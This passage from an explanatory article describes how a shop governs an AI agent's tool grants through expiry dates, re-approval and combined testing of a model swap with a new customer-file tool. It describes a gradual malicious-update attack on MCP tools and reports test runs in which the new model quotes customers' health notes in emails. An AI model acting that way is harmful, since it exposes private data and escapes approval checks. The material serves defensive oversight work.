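Automatic expiry limits the damage from changes that no test catches. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Suppose the refund grant ends on 1 September unless its owner renews it. If she forgets the review, the agent loses the refund tool. The grant could also expire while she is on holiday and block legitimate refunds, so its limit might drop to £50 at first, with the grant ending a week later.

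Expiry dates don't replace triggers. In Bharti's check, 747 stored verdicts concerned descriptions that had actually changed, but only 13 of those verdicts had expired. Slightly more than half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The same could happen to the shop if the head of customer service approved a definition from last week's test system while the agent was already using a newer one. The comparison should therefore run once at approval.

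The periodic review is meant to catch whatever remains, and it should cover every grant. Bharti found that checking only the tools that have changed most in the past works badly. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already-listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and it would have missed the new servers, which made up about half of all those that changed. The shop has only three tools, so it can check them all.

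### Small changes that add up

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes malicious updates made gradually, through changes that are each too small to raise an alarm but together make a harmless tool harmful. An agent's access can also grow gradually without an attacker. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the task needs because that is quicker than redesigning the role.

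Suppose the shop classes any rise of up to 10% in the refund threshold as low-risk. Five 10% rises would take it from £200 to about £322 without the owner reviewing any of them. The shop can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one the owner fully reviewed, not with the previous version. The second rise would then count as 21% and go to her. The shop could also require a full review after a set number of low-risk changes, which would catch a series of wording edits that can't be measured as a percentage.

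How many small changes an organisation should allow is a matter of judgement. MCP's developers haven't settled the more basic question of how to treat changes after approval. The topics listed in the charter of MCP's security group include whether to handle such changes through versioning, through re-approval or as security incidents.

### A new model and a new tool in one week

Suppose the shop's model provider will withdraw model-a-02 on Friday, and the engineer wants to replace it with model-b-01. In the same week, the customer service team asks for read_customer_file so that the agent can take earlier complaints into account.

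On Monday, the engineer submits the new model, and the pipeline holds it back because it doesn't match the approved record. On Tuesday, the pipeline holds back the new tool as well. The old model continues to run with its three tools, so there is nothing to suspend. The engineer classes the model as a medium risk that affects all three grants, and the tool as a high risk because it reads notes about customers' health.

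She then replays 200 past conversations in a test system that moves no money and sends no email. To separate the effects of the two changes, she tests every combination and keeps the agent's instructions the same. The table shows how many conversations contained at least one call that the head of customer service wouldn't have approved (the numbers are invented):

| | Three existing tools | With read_customer_file |
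|---|---|---|
| model-a-02 | 4 | 5 |
| model-b-01 | 5 | 19 |

If the engineer had tested each change only against the existing agent, she would have found five bad conversations both times and might have approved both changes. The transcripts show that the new model opens customers' files much more often than the old one and quotes from them in emails.

On Thursday, the head of customer service approves the new model with the three existing tools but refuses read_customer_file. She asks for a narrower tool, to be reviewed separately, that returns only the dates and outcomes of earlier complaints. Limiting the data this way is safer than telling the model not to quote health notes, because even if the agent quoted none in 200 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or three such emails in a month with 200 emails.

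Five bad conversations in 200 tests are also weak evidence that the new model is as good as the old one, because its true rate of bad conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. So she lowers the approval threshold to £50 for the first two weeks. If a quarter of the shop's 240 monthly refunds are above £50, staff will have about two a day to approve, which is few enough to read properly. The lower threshold stays until she signs a new decision, so the grant won't widen if she forgets about it.

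```
Mon 10:05   rev-18   model-a-02 -> model-b-01       held back
Tue 14:30   rev-19   new tool read_customer_file    held back
Thu 16:00   rev-18   three grants renewed for model-b-01; refund approval above £50
Thu 16:05   rev-19   refused: returns health notes
Fri 09:00            model-b-01 live with three tools
```

Two weeks later, she reads the new model's refund requests, including the ones her staff rejected, and decides whether to restore the £200 threshold. The next quarterly review still happens on its scheduled date.
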